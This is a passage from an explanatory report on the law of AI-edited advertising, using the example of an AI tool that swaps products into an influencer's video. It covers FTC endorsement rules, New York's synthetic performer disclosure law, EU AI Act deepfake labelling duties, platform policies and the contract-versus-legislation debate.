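Suppose the influencer said in the original video, "I've used this every day for three months." If Buzzy replaces the product in her hand with a bottle that went on sale last week, her statement becomes false even though her words haven't changed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, explains in its Endorsement Guides how it applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to endorsements. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. An advertiser may paraphrase her but may not distort her opinion of the product. If the advertisement presents her as a user, she must have been one when she gave the endorsement.

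The FTC also has a binding rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024. It bars a business from publishing a testimonial about its own product if the business knows, or should know, that it materially misrepresents whether the person used the product or what she experienced. A testimonial can consist of her words, a demonstration or her likeness, so a silent clip of her smoothing B into her hair could count as one if viewers would take it as her own experience.

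Croke Fairchild argues that, under this rule, an advertisement in which an AI-generated "customer" recommends a product is unlawful even if the customer is labeled synthetic, because the endorsement itself is the violation. The same reasoning should apply to an invented endorsement by a real person. Viewers who see a small "edited with AI" label could easily assume that only the background was changed.

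The shop can avoid most of the problem by sending the influencer product B. If she tries it, likes it and approves the edited clip, the new endorsement can be honest even though nobody filmed it. Any claim about how long she has used B must still be true. As with any endorsement, the advertisement must disclose if she was paid.

When an actor plays a customer in an obviously scripted scene, viewers don't take the lines as the actor's own opinion, so Creati's request to change "the presenter's script" may be harmless. The shop would still need the actor's permission for new words in the actor's voice.

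### New York's label for invented performers

New York's new advertising law probably does not require a label on Creati's product swap. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose a "synthetic performer", a term that covers a digital performer who looks human but is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The definition therefore excludes an influencer whom viewers can still recognize.

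The law took effect on 9 June 2026. It would apply if the shop used Buzzy's character swap to replace the influencer with an invented woman. It might also apply if the shop altered the influencer's face until nobody could recognize her. A shop that disguises her to avoid a dispute over her likeness could therefore end up having to label the advertisement.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. The total for Creati's ten test versions would be $46,000 if each counted separately, or $1,000 if the whole campaign counted once. The penalty applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the performer is synthetic, and a shop that typed the request would clearly know.

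New York also changed its digital replica law in a companion bill. In the New York State Senate's text, that change deals with deceased people, so it doesn't help a living influencer. She has to rely on the older written-consent requirement, which the advertising law expressly leaves in place.

### The European Union's two kinds of label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the business that uses it professionally (the deployer). In the product-swap example, Creati is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

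| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-made or AI-altered video and offer a way to detect it | Creati, for a system on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The same duty | The provider of a system that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell viewers that a deep fake is artificial or altered | The shop | 2 August 2026 |

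The later date comes from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It was the only extension to Article 50, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* points out, so shops got no extra time to label deep fakes. Creati launched Buzzy as an editor in April and relaunched it in July, so the company should have had until this week to add the marks.

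Creati can use a mark that ByteDance or another model maker puts in the video, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark meets the rules. The mark also has to survive ordinary changes to the file. If a shop trims a Buzzy clip and adds captions in another program, exporting it can strip out the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the video. A watermark hidden in the picture is more likely to survive.

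#### Is a product swap a deep fake?

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines of 20 July, AI-made or AI-altered content is a deepfake if it meets four tests: it appreciably resembles its subject; the subject is a person, object, place, entity or event; the subject exists or plausibly could exist; and the content falsely appears authentic or truthful. Consumer goods count as objects, and a shop's video can qualify even if the shop doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

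The swapped video easily passes the first three tests, since it shows a recognizable woman holding a realistic bottle. For the fourth, the Commission asks whether the content truthfully shows how people behaved and how objects were used. The influencer never held product B, so viewers would probably get a false impression of what she did and how the product was used.

The shop's one reasonable counterargument is that the Commission considers "compositions and arrangements of existing products" in advertisements likely to have only a minor effect on whether viewers see the advertisement as authentic. The Commission says, for example, that a real car against an AI-generated background is not a deep fake if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. But that image doesn't suggest that a particular person has chosen to drive the car, so the exception fits a catalogue picture of B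 much better than a video in which an influencer recommends it.

The guidelines contain a closer example, which Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* highlights for advertisers. An AI-manipulated video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a real sponsored product doesn't qualify for the lighter disclosure that the Act allows for evidently artistic or fictional works. The influencer in Creati's example is real, but the video has the same purpose, so the shop will probably need an ordinary label.

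The Commission also counts AI-generated product images as deep fakes if they make the product look better than it is or different from the real one. If Buzzy draws B with a fuller bottle or a glossier finish, the shop could have to label the video even if the influencer never appears in it. A label wouldn't excuse the misleading picture, because separate EU consumer law bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics.

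#### What viewers have to see

Creati's hidden mark does not satisfy the shop's duty, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in June, a video should carry a visible label containing the letters "AI" at the beginning. The label should reappear at regular intervals where possible and stay on screen long enough for people to notice it. The code also encourages businesses to state whether AI generated or modified the content, and includes a separate icon for modified content.

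The label "AI-modified" would suit the product swap better than "AI-generated", which might make viewers think the influencer herself is fake. "Product added with AI" would be clearer still. Businesses have a reason to resist any such label, because labels cut clicks by nearly a third in the New York University and Emory University test of still pictures.

PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* explains that Article 50 is binding, although the guidelines and the code are not. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies, so a shop with a yearly turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

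A shop outside Europe may also have to comply. Bird & Bird reads the guidelines as covering content that the business expects people to use in the EU or puts on the globally accessible internet. It is less clear who has the duty if the influencer makes the swap herself with Buzzy and posts the result. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that it is unclear when an individual creator counts as a "deployer". If she posts the video for a paid promotion, she is probably acting professionally.

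### Smaller edits

The European Commission says small repairs, such as removing a passer-by or adjusting the lighting, may be too insignificant to create a deep fake. It says this depends on how the edit affects viewers, so even a simple repair can need a label in some advertisements. The table applies that test to Buzzy's other uses. Its exceptions are illustrations that don't come from the Commission's guidelines.

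| Edit | Likely EU label for the shop | When the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a passer-by | None | A hotel removes the crowd from a beach it calls quiet |
| Correct the light | None | The new light changes the shade of a lipstick |
| Make the background more high-tech | None if it is plainly decoration | The new room looks like a laboratory the company doesn't have |
| Fix eye contact | Probably none | A customer reading a prepared text now seems to speak from memory |
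| Replace the presenter with an invented person | A visible label | The new presenter is an obvious cartoon |

Removing a passer-by can reduce the need for permission, because that person no longer appears in the advertisement. Correcting the lighting doesn't give the influencer a new opinion or a new product to promote, so an ordinary editing clause should usually cover it. Creati's duty to put a hidden mark in the file has its own exceptions, for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the original, so a repair that needs no visible label could still need the hidden mark.

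### TikTok, YouTube and China

The platform where the shop posts the video may require a label even if the law doesn't. TikTok has required people to disclose realistic AI-made scenes since 2023. In March 2024, YouTube introduced a similar rule for altered footage that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Both the product swap and the changed script fit that description. YouTube exempted minor changes such as colour correction and lighting filters.

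Since September 2025, China has required AI services and platforms to label synthetic content with a sign that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An older rule, from January 2023, is more useful to the influencer because it requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt their customers to inform the person being edited and get their separate consent. A prompt like this in Buzzy would reach the shop owner just before the edit, when it is still easy to call the influencer.

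### What Buzzy asks of its customers

Filmora lists Pro as the cheapest Buzzy plan with face uploads, but paying for it doesn't show that the person in the video has consented. It is unclear whether Buzzy asks for proof of consent, adds a visible label, or includes provenance data (a record of where a file came from and how it changed) in the exported video.

Similar services put the responsibility on the customer. MakeUGC, which also makes AI advertisements, says in its terms that users are "solely responsible for verifying rights before commercial use". Buzzy may well do the same. Such a clause helps the company in a dispute with its customer, but the influencer never agreed to it, and it doesn't warn her.

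Zhang has argued for openness about Creati's synthetic presenters, telling AIM Research in 2025 that "people will accept AI ambassadors if brands are honest about it." Honesty matters at least as much when the presenter is real, because viewers may already know and trust her. But the "seamless product replacement" promised in the April release would, if perfectly seamless, give viewers no sign of the edit unless the shop added one.

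### Are contracts enough?

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act want a legal right that doesn't depend on what someone negotiated. An influencer with a small following may sign whatever a brand sends her, and a contract from 2023 could contain a broad editing clause that neither side meant to cover product swaps. If the brand uses that clause to attach her face to a bad product, her followers will blame her. If the brand had to describe the intended uses, she would at least know its plans.

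The argument for relying on contracts is that the two sides can agree on terms that suit them. Some influencers would sell the right to swap in any product from a range, perhaps for a yearly fee, without having to film for that brand again. Publicity law already gives many of them something to bargain with. If every small edit needed a new signature, shops would have to pay lawyers to approve changes as minor as lighting.

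Critics also worry about how new rules would affect everyone else. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the Act would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The bill as introduced would require platforms to remove a replica after a valid complaint, and some might also remove lawful parodies to be safe. In *NY Legislature Passes the Nation’s First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill*, the advertising agencies' trade group 4A's criticizes a related New York bill because disclosure rules bring uncertainty and extra work for brands.

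These objections are stronger against broad rules for platforms than against a narrow rule for advertisers. A shop that wants an influencer to recommend something new already knows who she is and has probably paid her before. Asking her to approve a named product or a new line of script would take one message and a signature. The original contract could still cover routine repairs. Viewers would need separate protection, because they are not party to the contract and can't tell from the video whether she has ever tried the product.
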